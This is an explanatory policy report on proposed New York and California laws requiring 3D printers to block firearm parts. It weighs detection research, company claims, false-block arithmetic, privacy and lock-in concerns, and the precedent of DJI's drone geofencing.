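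This is weak evidence that a printer could recognise gun parts, which Pham and colleagues left for later work. They name firearm and knife as the test classes and do not report how many harmless models they used. If the two outputs stood for firearm and knife, the accuracy does not measure how often the system would wrongly block harmless objects. They also downloaded models from public websites, where people often post several versions of one design, and they do not describe any step to prevent versions of the same design from appearing in both training and testing.

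Pham and colleagues reserved 20% of the 4,000 models for testing, which would be 800, but no whole number of correct answers out of 800 gives the reported 99.72%. That figure may be an average over several runs. Their comparison with earlier methods, which scored between 62.54% and 75.66%, is not very informative, because those scores are for finding things like chairs, mugs and aeroplanes.

A classifier can also work from points sampled from an object's surface or from pictures of it from many angles, and Columbia University trained a network on each. *Srch3D*, a research project on searching 3D models, used a much larger collection of everyday designs. Its network trained on 237,864 files and put most of another 60,192 in the right one of 44 categories. Classifiers can evidently handle a large and varied collection, but nobody in that test was trying to disguise an object.

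### Reading the toolpath

A printer follows its toolpath with "no overall idea of what it is printing", as EFF puts it, so a gate in the firmware has to work out the shape from the positions the nozzle moves to. One advantage of checking at this stage is that the gate examines what the printer is about to make, whichever slicer the user chose.

One model can have many toolpaths, though. An object 40 mm tall has 200 layers if each is 0.2 mm thick, and 250 if each is 0.16 mm thick. The toolpath also includes the filling inside the object and any temporary supports. A toolpath detector therefore has to recognize a gun part despite changes that users make for ordinary reasons, as well as deliberate disguises.

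Researchers at Syracuse University and the University at Buffalo published two experiments on this in 2018. In *C3PO*, they plotted the starting point of each printing movement as seen from above, the front and the side. This turned each toolpath into three pictures of 128 × 128 pixels. A neural network then sorted the objects into ten classes, including pistols, gun parts, toy guns, cups and horses. It was right 92.1% of the time using one picture and 93.6% using all three.

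The 62,200 pictures for this test came from only 22 models, each turned to many angles. The researchers then divided the pictures at random between training and testing. The network had therefore almost certainly trained on other views of every object in the test, so the result shows that it could recognise those objects from new angles, but not that it could recognise a new gun. The accuracy also can't be converted into a miss rate, because mistaking a pistol for a revolver counts as an error even though a printer would refuse both.

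The same researchers tried identifying objects before the print was complete. They simulated a camera that took a picture after every five layers, and the network stopped as soon as its confidence in one class passed a set level. This table gives the results for the better of the two networks they tried:

| Confidence required | Average number of pictures before deciding | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
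| 0.1 | 19 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 41 | 44.7% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 68.5% |
| 0.7 | 71 | 78.4% |

A complete print gave about 100 pictures on average. At the highest setting, the printer would therefore have made about 70% of the object before the network classified it, and the network would still have been wrong more than a fifth of the time. At the lowest setting, the network did little better than guessing among ten classes. The simulation also left out poor light and a print head blocking the view, which a real camera would face.

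The other experiment, *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing*, reports a higher accuracy of 98.16%. It used 61,340 pictures made from 30 models, covering four classes of gun and six of other objects. But the researchers manually removed the pictures they could not recognise. A printer has to classify every job, including objects that are hard to recognise from the angle the user chose.

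### A test with disguised files

Researchers at Columbia University tested files altered to escape detection, which none of the 2018 experiments had done. They collected 28 designs for a device that converts a Glock pistol into a machine gun, then wrote programs to disguise them. These programs rotated and moved the model, added small random bumps to its surface, rebuilt the surface from new triangles, reordered the file or added broken geometry that might crash a poorly written detector. This produced about 9,200 shapes from the 28 designs. For comparison, the researchers used about 4,400 harmless shapes, including mechanical parts and scans of everyday objects.

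They set aside roughly 4,000 of the disguised devices and 1,000 of the harmless shapes for the final test:

| Detector | Score (AUC) | Time per file |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration signature | 1.0000 | 107 ms |
| Classifier using pictures | 0.9989 | 119 ms |
| Classifier using surface points | 0.9938 | 46 ms |
| File hashing | 0.50 | 1 ms |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen device a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless shape. Guessing gives 0.5. The vibration signature's unrounded AUC was 0.99999809, so it scored the harmless shape above the device in about eight of the four million possible pairs. It missed two devices and blocked no harmless shapes.

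These results are much better than those of 2018, even though the test was harder. They also undermine the claim that small changes to a file would defeat any detector. The researchers ran everything on a MacBook Air, and a delay of a tenth of a second would hardly bother someone waiting for a slicer. The researchers conclude that "the technology is there".

That is fair for known designs of this device. The test shapes were new to the detectors, but they were apparently disguised versions of designs already in the catalogue, averaging more than 300 shapes per design. The researchers acknowledge that the detectors would miss a genuinely new design, and call this the most likely form of evasion in practice. They expect the methods to work as well on other gun parts, but have not yet tested this.

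The test was also too small to establish a very low rate of false blocks. A detector that wrongly blocked 0.3% of harmless shapes would still have about a 5% chance of blocking none out of 1,000. The researchers want a rate below 0.01%, and showing that with the same confidence would take about 30,000 harmless shapes with no false blocks. They say they have enough data for a larger test but were unwilling to copy the real device files to a shared server.

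The choice of harmless shapes matters as well as the number. The researchers do not report choosing harmless objects that closely resemble the devices, such as Mir's S-shaped wall hanger. Their disguising programs also could not try something else after the detector rejected a file, as a person with a printer could.

### What the companies claim

Companies make claims at least as strong as Columbia's and have published much less to support them. In *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns* (Lieb, 2026), Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio company that develops software for searching 3D models by shape, says geometric search is "mature" and ready for this use. Solomon Diamond, an engineer at Dartmouth College, compared the idea to a phone app that identifies plants from photographs. Geometric search may well be mature for finding parts in a manufacturer's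 catalogue, but someone printing a gun part might disguise it, which an engineer searching a catalogue has no reason to do. No test of Physna's software on gun parts appears to be public.

Print&Go, the Spanish company behind 3D GUN'T, claims to compare files with a library of known firearms and to use AI to spot other files that look like guns. Tom's Hardware's *3D printing companies turn to AI to block production of ghost guns* points out that harmless toys and props could trigger the AI check. The Manhattan District Attorney cited the product in a March 2025 letter urging Creality, a Chinese printer maker, to adopt such tools, and several bills have cited it too. Yet All3DP's *Lawmakers vs Logic* found no information about it beyond a 2024 press release.

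3DPrinterOS, which runs a cloud service for managing printers, is developing a gun-part detector with Montclair State University. Fabbaloo's *3DPrinterOS and Montclair State University Partner to Detect 3D Printed Gun Parts* suggests labelling the features of each gun part in the training data, so that the detector could find them inside a larger object. It says that catching 90% of gun parts would be pretty good, but that the detector should block almost no harmless objects. No results from the project seem to have appeared.

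Thingiverse, a website where people share printable designs, already uses automated detection. It upgraded its system after the District Attorney's investigators found hundreds of gun-related files there, according to 3D Printing Industry's *Platform Tightens Controls Amid Regulatory Pressure Over 3D Printed Firearm Files*. The software only flags files, and a person decides whether to remove them. A home printer would have no one reviewing its flags, so it would need a more accurate detector than a website does.

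Printago, which also makes software for managing printers, refuses to scan files and quotes the electronics company Adafruit's view that "you cannot reliably detect firearms from geometry alone". Printago has an interest in reassuring customers who don't want anyone to inspect their files, and it gives no error rates either.

Supporters of the laws have sometimes claimed more than the evidence shows. Everytown told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the technology to identify and block gun prints "already exists". Columbia's experiment supports this for disguised copies of 28 devices, but there is no comparable public result for frames, receivers and other parts.

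### Does shape determine function?

Adafruit's objection concerns more than the accuracy of today's software. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The gate knows the shape of the object in one job and little else.
2. Whether that object works as a gun part also depends on its material, the other parts around it, any work someone does on it after printing, and how people use it.
3. Two jobs can therefore have the same shape even though one will become a gun part and the other something harmless.
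4. A gate that decides by shape must treat both jobs alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and no improvement in shape recognition would avoid it. The premises are also mostly true. A toolpath contains some information besides shape, such as the nozzle temperature, which hints at the type of plastic, but it doesn't show what the owner will do with the object.

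Material matters for ordinary objects too. A spanner printed in rubbery plastic is useless, but the same design printed in stiff nylon may turn a bolt. A film prop could have the same outside shape as a working part. Fabbaloo's *A Proposal to Prevent 3D Printed Weapons?*, a reply to the C3PO researchers, notes that separate parts may only become a weapon when someone assembles them. To account for this, a system would have to track what people print over time and on every printer they use, which the article calls ridiculous. It also notes that airlines treat a butter knife as a weapon.

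A gun needs only a few simple mechanical functions. EFF also argues that an infinite number of designs could perform them, or be altered to do so, which means no library can contain them all. New York and California both define forbidden parts partly by function, so a library of known shapes can only approximate what the law forbids.

Still, the argument proves only that a shape-based gate can't be perfect, and doesn't show how often it would be wrong. That depends on how many ordinary objects closely resemble gun parts. Weinberg and Mir have both given plausible examples, but nobody has published a count. In Columbia's test, the best detector wrongly blocked none of 1,000 objects, which suggests that close lookalikes of the conversion devices tested are uncommon in a general collection of objects. Larger or plainer parts could have many more lookalikes.

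A gun part's function also limits its shape. If a printed part has to fit a factory-made gun, its designer can't freely change the places where they meet. According to Everytown's *Printing Violence* (2025), the most common 3D-printed guns in the United States combine a printed frame or receiver with parts bought from ordinary suppliers. A detector could in principle use these limits, but they would help less with guns made almost entirely of printed parts, because the designer can change all the parts together.

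Columbia's researchers think that, to catch new designs, software would have to assess whether a shape could function as a device. It would need data or assumptions about what the part was made of and what it would be attached to. Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing this approach on gun parts.

### Popular designs

Supporters can reply that a printer doesn't need to recognise every possible gun. Designing a working gun takes skill and testing, so most people who print guns probably download a design. If they mostly choose the same few designs, a small library of them could cover most attempts.

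Everytown cites a website's claims that people had downloaded one pistol design more than 15,000 times and one conversion device more than 11,000 times. It also cites a 2023 study that found more than 1,000 different gun files at 2,100 places online. A computer could compare one signature with a library of that size in very little time.

However, the download counts come from the site that hosts the files, and they don't show how many files people printed. The study also found a large surge of new designs in 2021 and 2022. Everytown describes an online community whose members test each other's designs and publish improved versions. A detector would presumably catch some of these versions because they closely resemble the originals, but miss others.

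A simple calculation shows what is missing. Let *k* be the share of attempted gun prints that use a design in the library, or a disguised copy of one, and let *r* be the share of those that the detector recognises. If it catches nothing else, the share of all attempts that it catches is:

caught = k × r

Suppose *k* is 60%. Raising *r* from 99% to 99.95% increases the share caught from 59.4% to just under 60%. Raising *k* from 60% to 70% adds about ten percentage points. Columbia measured *r* for one kind of device and found it close to 100%. Nobody has published a measurement of *k*. Police laboratories could estimate it by comparing the printed guns they recover with known designs, although those guns might not be typical of all printed guns.

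The reply about popular designs is therefore persuasive given today's habits, but it may not hold once printers start refusing those designs, because people would then have a reason to look for new ones. Generative AI could also make new shapes easier to produce. *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (2026) compares programs that turn a picture into a 3D model and finds that some preserve harmful features significantly better than others. It also tests ways of restraining these programs, but it does not test whether a printer would recognise the shapes they produce or show that those shapes would work as gun parts.

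Banknotes are easier to recognise than gun parts. A counterfeit has to look like a real note, so a detector that examines appearance is checking the property the counterfeit depends on. A gun part has to work mechanically, and its appearance is only a clue to its function. Central banks also add marks to their notes so that machines can detect them, whereas people who design printed guns have no reason to make detection easier. Everytown reports that some of these designers include advice on avoiding detection with their files.

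## Whom would gun-blocking printers stop, and whom would they hinder?

Gun-blocking printers would probably stop some inexperienced people from making a gun, but they would do much less to stop people who make guns to sell. Nobody knows how many printed guns come from each group. The blocking would burden everyone who buys a new printer, and very few of them want to print a gun.

### How many guns are printed?

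A privately made firearm, or ghost gun, is a gun made by someone without a manufacturer's licence, usually with no serial number. The main national count comes from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that traces guns for the police. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* reports that police recovered and submitted 1,629 for tracing in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023. The seven-year total was 92,702, which Everytown (2026) puts at 4% of all crime guns that police recovered and traced.

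These figures don't show how many of the guns came from 3D printers. The early guns were typically pistols assembled from commercial kits. ATF also counts machine-gun conversion devices, because federal law treats each one as a machine gun even when it isn't attached to anything. Some people print these devices and others buy them, but ATF doesn't say how many were printed.

| Year | Privately made firearms traced | Conversion devices among them | All others |
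|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

Without the conversion devices, the count fell by about 11% between 2022 and 2023. The size of the fall is uncertain because another ATF table lists fewer conversion devices for the same two years. ATF also thinks that part of the long rise came from police getting better at recognising and reporting these weapons, and that police forces have many more that they never submitted. De Biasi, Braga and colleagues wrote in *Ghost Guns and Crime* (2024) that very little was known about which types police recover.

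Some police departments count printed guns separately, and Everytown has collected their figures. WUFT's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) reports that 20 cities recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024. These are still a small share of recovered guns. Everytown's full data cover nearly 350,000 guns from more than 50 cities over five years, or about 70,000 a year. Even if the 20 cities recovered only a quarter of those, printed guns would be less than 2% of their 2024 total.

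Conversion devices may be the larger problem. In its December 2025 report on crime guns, Everytown says 28 cities recovered more than 1,100 devices for Glock pistols in 2024. Since August 2024, ATF's tracing system has been able to record whether an item was 3D-printed, which may lead to better national data, but no national total from it appears to be public yet.

Recoveries of ghost guns in California fell 37% between 2021 and 2025, from 10,969 to 6,940, according to the California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026). Recoveries of all crime guns without serial numbers, including antiques and guns with their numbers removed, fell 33%, from 13,251 to 8,877. During this period the state sued ghost-gun companies and broadly prohibited the sale of unfinished gun parts. In Everytown's city data, guns made from the kits of one large supplier, Polymer80,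 fell 43% between 2022 and 2024, after lawsuits and new regulations.

None of this required printers to block guns. But California doesn't count printed guns separately either, so a fall in kit guns could hide a rise in printed ones. The state evidently believes this is happening, since the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Releases 5-Year Strategic Plan to Reduce Gun Violence* (2026) calls the role of printed guns "fast-growing".

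The fall in kit guns is encouraging for supporters of the printer laws because it suggests that pressure on a few suppliers works, and printer manufacturers would be the next suppliers to press. The comparison is limited, though, because gun kits are only for making guns, while printers have thousands of other uses.

### Young and first-time makers

Supporters point first to people who can't legally buy a gun. A 16-year-old would fail the background check in a gun shop, but could download a design and print a gun on a printer that costs a few hundred dollars. California already prohibits anyone without a state manufacturing licence from printing a gun. In its April 2026 analysis of AB 2047, the California Assembly's Judiciary Committee wrote that in reality nothing stops people from doing it.

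Everytown told the committee that the state had to intervene at the point of manufacture. The California Police Chiefs Association similarly argued that police should not have to rely solely on enforcement after somebody has made a gun. On this view, blocking software doesn't need to stop everyone. If a teenager gives up when the printer won't make the part, there is one fewer untraceable gun, whatever more experienced people do.

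The same reasoning led central banks to put detectors in copiers, but it is somewhat weaker for guns. An office worker could copy a banknote in a minute, on impulse. Printing a gun part can take hours, and most printed guns also need parts from a shop, so the maker has usually planned ahead and may not give up at the first refusal. But a beginner who has just learned to use the printer may not know what to try next.

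Young people are a substantial minority of those found with privately made firearms, according to ATF figures. Where police knew the person's age, under-18s made up 6% in 2022 and 2023, up from 3.8% in the previous five years, and people aged 18 to 24 made up another 33%. But these people didn't necessarily make the guns. In ATF's trafficking investigations involving privately made firearms, only 3 of the 421 traffickers whose age was known were under 18. Many teenagers may have got their guns from an adult. If so, blocking gun parts on the teenagers' own printers would have made no difference.

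Some of the young people in supporters' examples are not beginners. Everytown cites an 18-year-old in San Jose whose bedroom contained two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns, and a 16-year-old student in San Diego accused of supplying firearms. Someone who can make 27 guns has probably learned enough to look for a way around a printer's block.

### Skilled hobbyists

A hobbyist who builds and modifies printers could probably get around a gun-blocking system easily, because they may already own a printer without one or know how to replace the software. EFF points out that people can even build a printer from scratch with common equipment.

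How much this matters depends on what hobbyists do with their guns. Someone who prints a pistol as an engineering project and locks it away is breaking the law in California but may never harm anyone. No published data seem to show how often such guns are used in crimes. Hobbyists could have more effect by publishing workarounds that beginners can follow.

The NRA complains that these laws restrict only responsible, law-abiding people. This objection is weak for home printing in California, where printing a gun without a licence is already illegal, but stronger in states that allow home-made guns. EFF expects manufacturers to sell the same software everywhere because maintaining two versions costs more. If so, a hobbyist's new printer in one of those states could refuse a job that is legal there.

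### Traffickers

People who make guns to sell account for a larger share of the guns than of the makers, because each makes many. Suppose that 90 people each print one gun and ten sellers each print 30, or 390 guns in total. A gate that stopped all 90 casual makers but none of the sellers would stop 90% of the makers but prevent only 23% of the guns. If it also stopped three sellers, it would prevent 46%. These numbers are invented, but police reportedly found about 30 guns in the San Jose bedroom.

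Many traffickers of privately made firearms make the guns themselves. ATF opened 316 trafficking investigations involving these firearms between 2017 and 2021 and identified the roles of 390 traffickers, 183 of whom made the guns. One investigation led to a convicted felon in Wisconsin who was printing guns in his basement and trading some of them for methamphetamine. Another led to a man in Ohio who said he had been making guns since 2020 and had sold at least four complete guns and six receivers.

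Sellers lose income when a printer refuses a job, so they have a reason to find one that doesn't, and each may need only one, though some would still struggle. About 29% of the traffickers whose backgrounds ATF knew had no known criminal activity, and some of them may have been following instructions without much technical knowledge. Blocking could at least slow them down.

Sellers can also get guns in other ways, much as counterfeiters can switch to another method of making notes. The 316 investigations were only 3.3% of ATF's trafficking cases. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, supported blocking by citing a case in Santa Rosa, California, where police seized three printers and 167 guns. But 150 of those guns had obliterated serial numbers and so were presumably factory-made, which means that perfect blocking in all three printers could have prevented at most 17.

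### Printers without a gate

Opponents also point to the printers people already have. Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing told Lieb that there are more than 3 million worldwide, up from about 30,000 in 2012. Neither state's law requires owners to replace them. Decker expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere.

This objection should weaken with time, at least for beginners. If one in five of today's remaining printers went out of use each year, which is a guess, about 33% would be left after five years and 11% after ten. A teenager who bought or borrowed a printer would then probably get one with a gate, though somebody who looked for an old one could still find it.

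Every printer sold before blocking is required adds to the number without it. That is an argument for acting early, and supporters make it. Nick Suplina of Everytown said in The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025) that recoveries of printed guns were doubling or tripling each year in certain cities, a rate he recognised from the early years of kit guns.

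Open firmware is a more lasting problem because it affects new printers too. California dropped its proposal to criminalize disabling the blocking feature, and New York never criminalized it. Makers could also turn to other tools. New York's law covers computer-controlled mills, but California's apparently doesn't, and neither covers hand tools. About 96% of traced crime guns were not privately made, so someone whose printer blocks a gun part might buy a stolen gun instead.

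In June 2026, California lawmakers softened the standard the gate had to meet. The bill had required it to "effectively prevent" a technically skilled user from evading detection, but now required it to "substantially reduce the likelihood of foreseeable circumvention attempts". Mir and Braun (2026), in *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme*, took this to mean that lawmakers had stopped pretending the technology would work. The new wording also described more accurately what such a gate could do. The August amendments removed that wording too.

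### How many refusals would be correct?

Even accurate gun-blocking printers would mostly block harmless jobs if gun parts were rare enough. Suppose people send these printers 10 million jobs, of which 100 are gun parts. If the printers block 95% of the gun parts and 0.1% of everything else, they block 95 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless jobs. These rates and job counts are invented, since nobody has published real ones.

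The gate correctly blocks 95 jobs and misses five. It also blocks 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 jobs, which is about 10,000. Of roughly 10,095 blocked jobs, 95 are gun parts, so fewer than 1% of the blocks are right. In general:

share of blocks that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of jobs that are gun parts, *d* is the share of gun parts the gate catches, and *f* is the share of harmless jobs it blocks.

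The share of blocks that are right depends far more on the false-block rate than on how many gun parts the gate catches. Even if the gate caught all 100, only 1% of its blocks would be right. For half the blocks to be right, the gate could wrongly block only 95 of the 9,999,900 harmless jobs, or about 1 in 105,000. The Columbia University researchers who tested detectors on disguised files wanted a rate below 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 10,000, the gate would wrongly block 1,000 harmless jobs, and about 9% of all blocks would be right.

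The result also depends heavily on how common gun parts are. The next table keeps the 95% and 0.1% figures and changes only the number of gun parts.

| Gun parts per 10 million jobs | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are right | False-block rate needed for half to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,053,000 |
| 100 | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 105,000 |
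| 1,000 | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% | 1 in 10,500 |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% | 1 in 1,050 |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,900 | 91% | 1 in 104 |

About 1 job in 1,000 would have to be a gun part for half of this gate's blocks to be correct. If the world's 3 million printers each ran one job a week, that would mean 156,000 gun-part jobs a year. Police recovery figures give no reason to expect that many, but they don't rule it out, because one gun may need several jobs and police recover only some of the guns people make. The share of gun-part jobs also varies from place to place, and in a school where nobody prints them, every block would be a mistake.

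The harm from false blocks depends on what happens after a refusal. At a false-block rate of 0.1%, someone who prints twice a week would see a false block about once every ten years on average. That is a minor nuisance if the printer only shows a message. It would be far more serious if the printer reported each block to the police, because in the original example about 99 of every 100 reports would concern a harmless job. At least one product on offer, 3D GUN'T, is meant to log jobs for the authorities.

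Some people would also face more false blocks than the average, since a gate that mistakes a certain type of pipe for a gun part will probably refuse it every time. Someone who designs pipe fittings for a living could be blocked every week, and so could people who make props and costumes. Mir and Braun point out that California's exemption for the entertainment industry suits large studios but leaves out independent film-makers and people who make costumes as a hobby.

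Supporters could accept all of this and still think the gate worthwhile. Suppose that 30 of the 95 correct blocks make the person give up, and that each false block delays a harmless user by five minutes. For every person who gave up, there would be about 333 false blocks, and other users would lose about 28 hours to them. If that person would otherwise have made a working gun, many people would consider 28 hours a small loss. The gate is harder to justify if a false block makes a business lose a day's work, or if most of the 30 would have got a gun some other way.

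The share of print jobs blocked can also overstate the share of people stopped, because someone who fails once may try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a person who tried ten times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would not be independent, since a detector that recognises one version of a part will probably recognise a similar one.

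### Who would see the designs?

EFF and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, another advocacy group, told the California committee that owners would have to send each print job to the manufacturer for checking, whether it was a medical device or equipment for a protest. Mir and Braun warn that a company's unreleased designs could reach the printer manufacturer, a government or, after a data breach, the public.

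The committee largely conceded the point, writing that users would generally have to accept some loss of privacy for the bill to work. It suggested there might be ways to limit what companies and governments did with the designs, but did not propose any.

But the check doesn't have to run on a remote server. The original bill allowed manufacturers to put the detector in the printer's own firmware. Many printers may lack the computing power for this, but the Columbia test suggests that a slicer could do it on an ordinary laptop. EFF objects that the slicer would still need internet access for updates, but it could download a new list of forbidden shapes without uploading the owner's designs, just as antivirus software can update without uploading the user's documents.

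The owner would still have to trust the company not to collect the designs. A state could prohibit such collection and require software that outside experts can inspect. Inspection would help more than a promise that users can't verify, like the one central banks made about the banknote detector.

Checking designs locally gives users more privacy but makes the check easier for a determined person to defeat. Someone with the detector on their own computer can test one altered design after another unobserved, whereas a server could flag a user who submits fifty versions of the same part. If the main purpose is to stop beginners, who are unlikely to run such tests, a state loses little by keeping the check local.

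New York has left this choice to its working group. EFF complains that the law doesn't require the group to work transparently or to include safeguards for consumers.

### Open firmware, small manufacturers and lock-in

Many owners replace their printer's firmware with an open-source version to add features or keep an old machine working. EFF argued in April 2026 that a California bill would effectively outlaw this by making it a crime to disable a printer's blocking software. Lawmakers then allowed open-source tools that included approved blocking software, but Mir and Braun thought the standards were too vague and unrealistic for open-source developers to meet. Lawmakers have since removed the crime from the bill.

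Manufacturers could still decide to prevent owners from removing the check. Both laws define blocking technology as technology that can ensure the printer won't run an unchecked job. Neither law specifies whether a printer meets that definition if its owner can remove the check in ten minutes, so a cautious company might lock the firmware.

Meeting the rules would also cost small manufacturers more per printer, because they would spread any fixed costs over fewer sales. As an invented example, suppose a company has to spend $500,000 a year on licences, testing and updates. That is 50 cents per printer if it sells a million a year, but $250 if it sells 2,000, which could be more than half the price of a cheap printer. EFF expects this advantage for large companies to leave buyers with fewer printers to choose from. A free detector, like the one central banks gave to software companies, would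 remove part of the cost.

EFF's other economic worry is lock-in, which makes it hard for customers to switch to another company's products. A manufacturer whose printers accept jobs only from its own slicer can block other companies' software and perhaps their plastic. EFF compares this with HP's approach to ink-jet printers. In April, EFF also warned that the original bill would let a manufacturer make an older model illegal to resell by no longer updating its gate. Lawmakers then added an exemption for private resale, but the August amendments removed it.

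Industrial customers are no longer exempt from California's ban. Fabbaloo noted in August that large manufacturers such as Stratasys and 3D Systems had so far said nothing, presumably because they thought the bill did not affect them.

States could reduce lock-in by requiring printers to accept jobs from any approved slicer. One possible method is "handshake authentication", which the original California bill mentioned as an alternative to putting the detector in the firmware or tying the printer to a single slicer. The bill did not explain the term, but presumably the slicer and printer would exchange messages proving that an approved detector had checked the job. Several companies could then supply slicers for the same printer. An open-source slicer could also work with the printer if it passed each job to a separate approved detector, although users who wanted to inspect all the code might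 still object to the detector.

### Other forbidden objects

Once printers can refuse gun parts, someone may want them to refuse other things. EFF mentions copyrighted designs, patented parts and politically sensitive objects. Photoshop users feared a similar expansion when they discovered the banknote detector, and Adobe denied planning one.

Printers would be easier to extend in this way than Photoshop was, because a shape detector needs only a copy of the object, while the banknote detector needs a signal in the picture. Whoever controls the library could add a political badge or a spare part for a washing machine, and every printer would refuse to print it after the next update.

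A detector would also have difficulty enforcing copyright and patents, because copying the same shape can be lawful or unlawful depending on the purpose. EFF gives the example of fair use, an exception in US copyright law that covers some copying for criticism or teaching.

The laws require printers to check only for firearms and related parts, so a state would have to change the law to forbid anything else. This gives some protection against governments, but a manufacturer could still choose to block other designs, for instance to protect its sales of spare parts. A state could prevent this by prohibiting the use of the check for anything except the listed weapons and by letting an independent auditor examine the library of blocked designs.

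### Appealing against a refusal

An EFF campaign page describes California's proposal as "censorship without recourse". New York's statute also gives the owners of wrongly blocked files no way to appeal, though the working group could recommend one.

An appeal could work much like signed authorisation. The owner would send the blocked file to a reviewer, who would sign it if it was harmless so that the printer would accept it. Reviews need not be expensive. If owners appealed all 10,000 wrongly blocked jobs in the earlier example and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take one full-time employee about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year.

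Owners would have to show the reviewer their designs, however, even if the original check had been entirely local. Reviewers might also get into the habit of approving every appeal, since few people would knowingly submit a gun part and nearly all appeals would be genuine. Since a signature is valid only for the exact file, someone refining a product might have to appeal again after every small change.

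## What happened when drones and DNA synthesisers were made to refuse?

For more than ten years, drones made by the Chinese company DJI refused to fly into airports, prisons and other restricted areas. DJI then replaced the refusal with a warning, even though a drone can detect its location far more reliably than a printer can identify what it is making. By contrast, companies that make DNA to order began checking for dangerous sequences voluntarily, and the US government is now making such checks a condition of research funding. One screening system lets approved researchers use certificates to get DNA that it would refuse to anyone else.

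### How a drone knew where not to fly

DJI introduced its no-fly zones in 2013. DJI (2025) describes them as a voluntary safety feature from a time when there were few rules for drones. The drone used GPS to find its position and compared it with a map of restricted zones, a process called geofencing. According to Fortune (2015), an app warned the pilot when the drone was in or near a zone, and the drone would not enter one.

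The check itself is simple geometry. If a zone is a circle with its centre at (*a*, *b*) and a radius of *r*, a drone at (*x*, *y*) is inside when:

(x − a)² + (y − b)² ≤ r²

Suppose a zone extends 2 km from the middle of an airport, and a drone is 1.2 km east and 1.5 km north of that point. The square of the drone's distance from the middle is 1.2² + 1.5² = 3.69, which is less than 2² = 4, so the drone refuses to take off. For a zone with an irregular outline, a program can draw a straight line from the drone to a point far outside the zone and count how often the line crosses the boundary. If the count is odd, the drone is inside. A small computer on the drone can do either check almost instantly, and nobody has to decide how closely a flight must resemble a forbidden one. The only doubtful cases are within a few metres of the boundary, where GPS errors matter.

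Mapping the restricted areas took more work than calculating whether a drone was inside one. In 2015 DJI was working with AirMap to add temporary restrictions set by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), such as those around stadiums during sports events. A drone had crashed into the stands at the US Open tennis tournament that year.

Anyone with a verified DJI account could unlock some restricted zones for a limited time. For other zones, pilots had to apply to DJI and wait for staff to review the request and issue an unlocking licence. A Colorado government page, *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, gave public safety agencies a model letter for these requests. The letter was to go on the agency's letterhead and include an assurance that FAA-certified pilots would fly the drones.

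The rule was exact about position, but whether a flight is legal also depends on whether the pilot has permission. The FAA can approve many flights near airports immediately through an automated service called LAANC. In a second post about the change, DJI acknowledged that a pilot with this approval still had to apply to the company and wait. Each refusal to fly for such a pilot was a false block, even though the drone had measured its position and applied its rule correctly. DJI had also based its airport zones on an international standard that did not always match the FAA's data, which left some pilots unsure where they could fly.

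In principle, DJI could have reduced the first problem by letting the drone accept the FAA's approval as a certificate. DJI does not explain in its posts why it didn't.

### Why DJI stopped refusing

On 13 January 2025, DJI's apps in the United States began showing the old no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones". A pilot who enters one sees an alert and can dismiss it. Because DJI delivered the change as an update, drones that people already owned also stopped refusing to enter these zones. The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports* reports that DJI, when asked, named no place in the United States where its drones would still refuse to fly.

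DJI's main reason was that aviation regulators hold the pilot responsible for obeying the rules. A manufacturer that blocks some flights makes part of the pilot's decision, and people may then blame it for a dangerous flight it allowed or a rescue it delayed. DJI did not say it feared lawsuits, but it said its manual reviews could hold up public safety agencies doing lifesaving work, and called such delays "simply unacceptable".

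DJI now says geofencing was always a tool for education and not enforcement. This is hard to reconcile with drones that would not take off. In 2015, DJI told customers that its drones would not fly by default into places that raised safety or security concerns.

The Verge suggested a political motive. The US government had labelled DJI a Chinese military company and was blocking some of its imports, so DJI had less reason to offer a safety feature that no law required. DJI denied any link to politics. The dates are consistent with its denial, since it had made the same change in the UK, Belgium, Germany, France and some other European countries from January 2024. But it reportedly kept compulsory no-fly zones around UK airports. If so, DJI could have kept a few in the United States too, and its general argument about pilots' responsibility does not explain why it kept none.

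DJI was legally free to stop blocking flights over airports. Fortune reported in 2015 that a bill from Senator Chuck Schumer to make geofencing compulsory had stalled, and ten years later an FAA spokesperson confirmed that the agency did not require it. In Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, the FAA added that pilots must get any authorisation they need, and that it had been testing equipment for detecting drones at airports.

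A check that was exact, reliable and easy to run was therefore not enough to keep DJI's geofence in place. Banknote detection is also voluntary, but the central banks want it and supply the software. DJI ran its geofence itself and dealt with the complaints, while the regulator relied on other methods.

The best-known critic of the change was Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of global policy. He called it a "remarkable shift in drone safety strategy" and worried most about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. He also said there was substantial evidence that geofencing had contributed to aviation safety, but he did not describe that evidence in the posts The Verge quotes.

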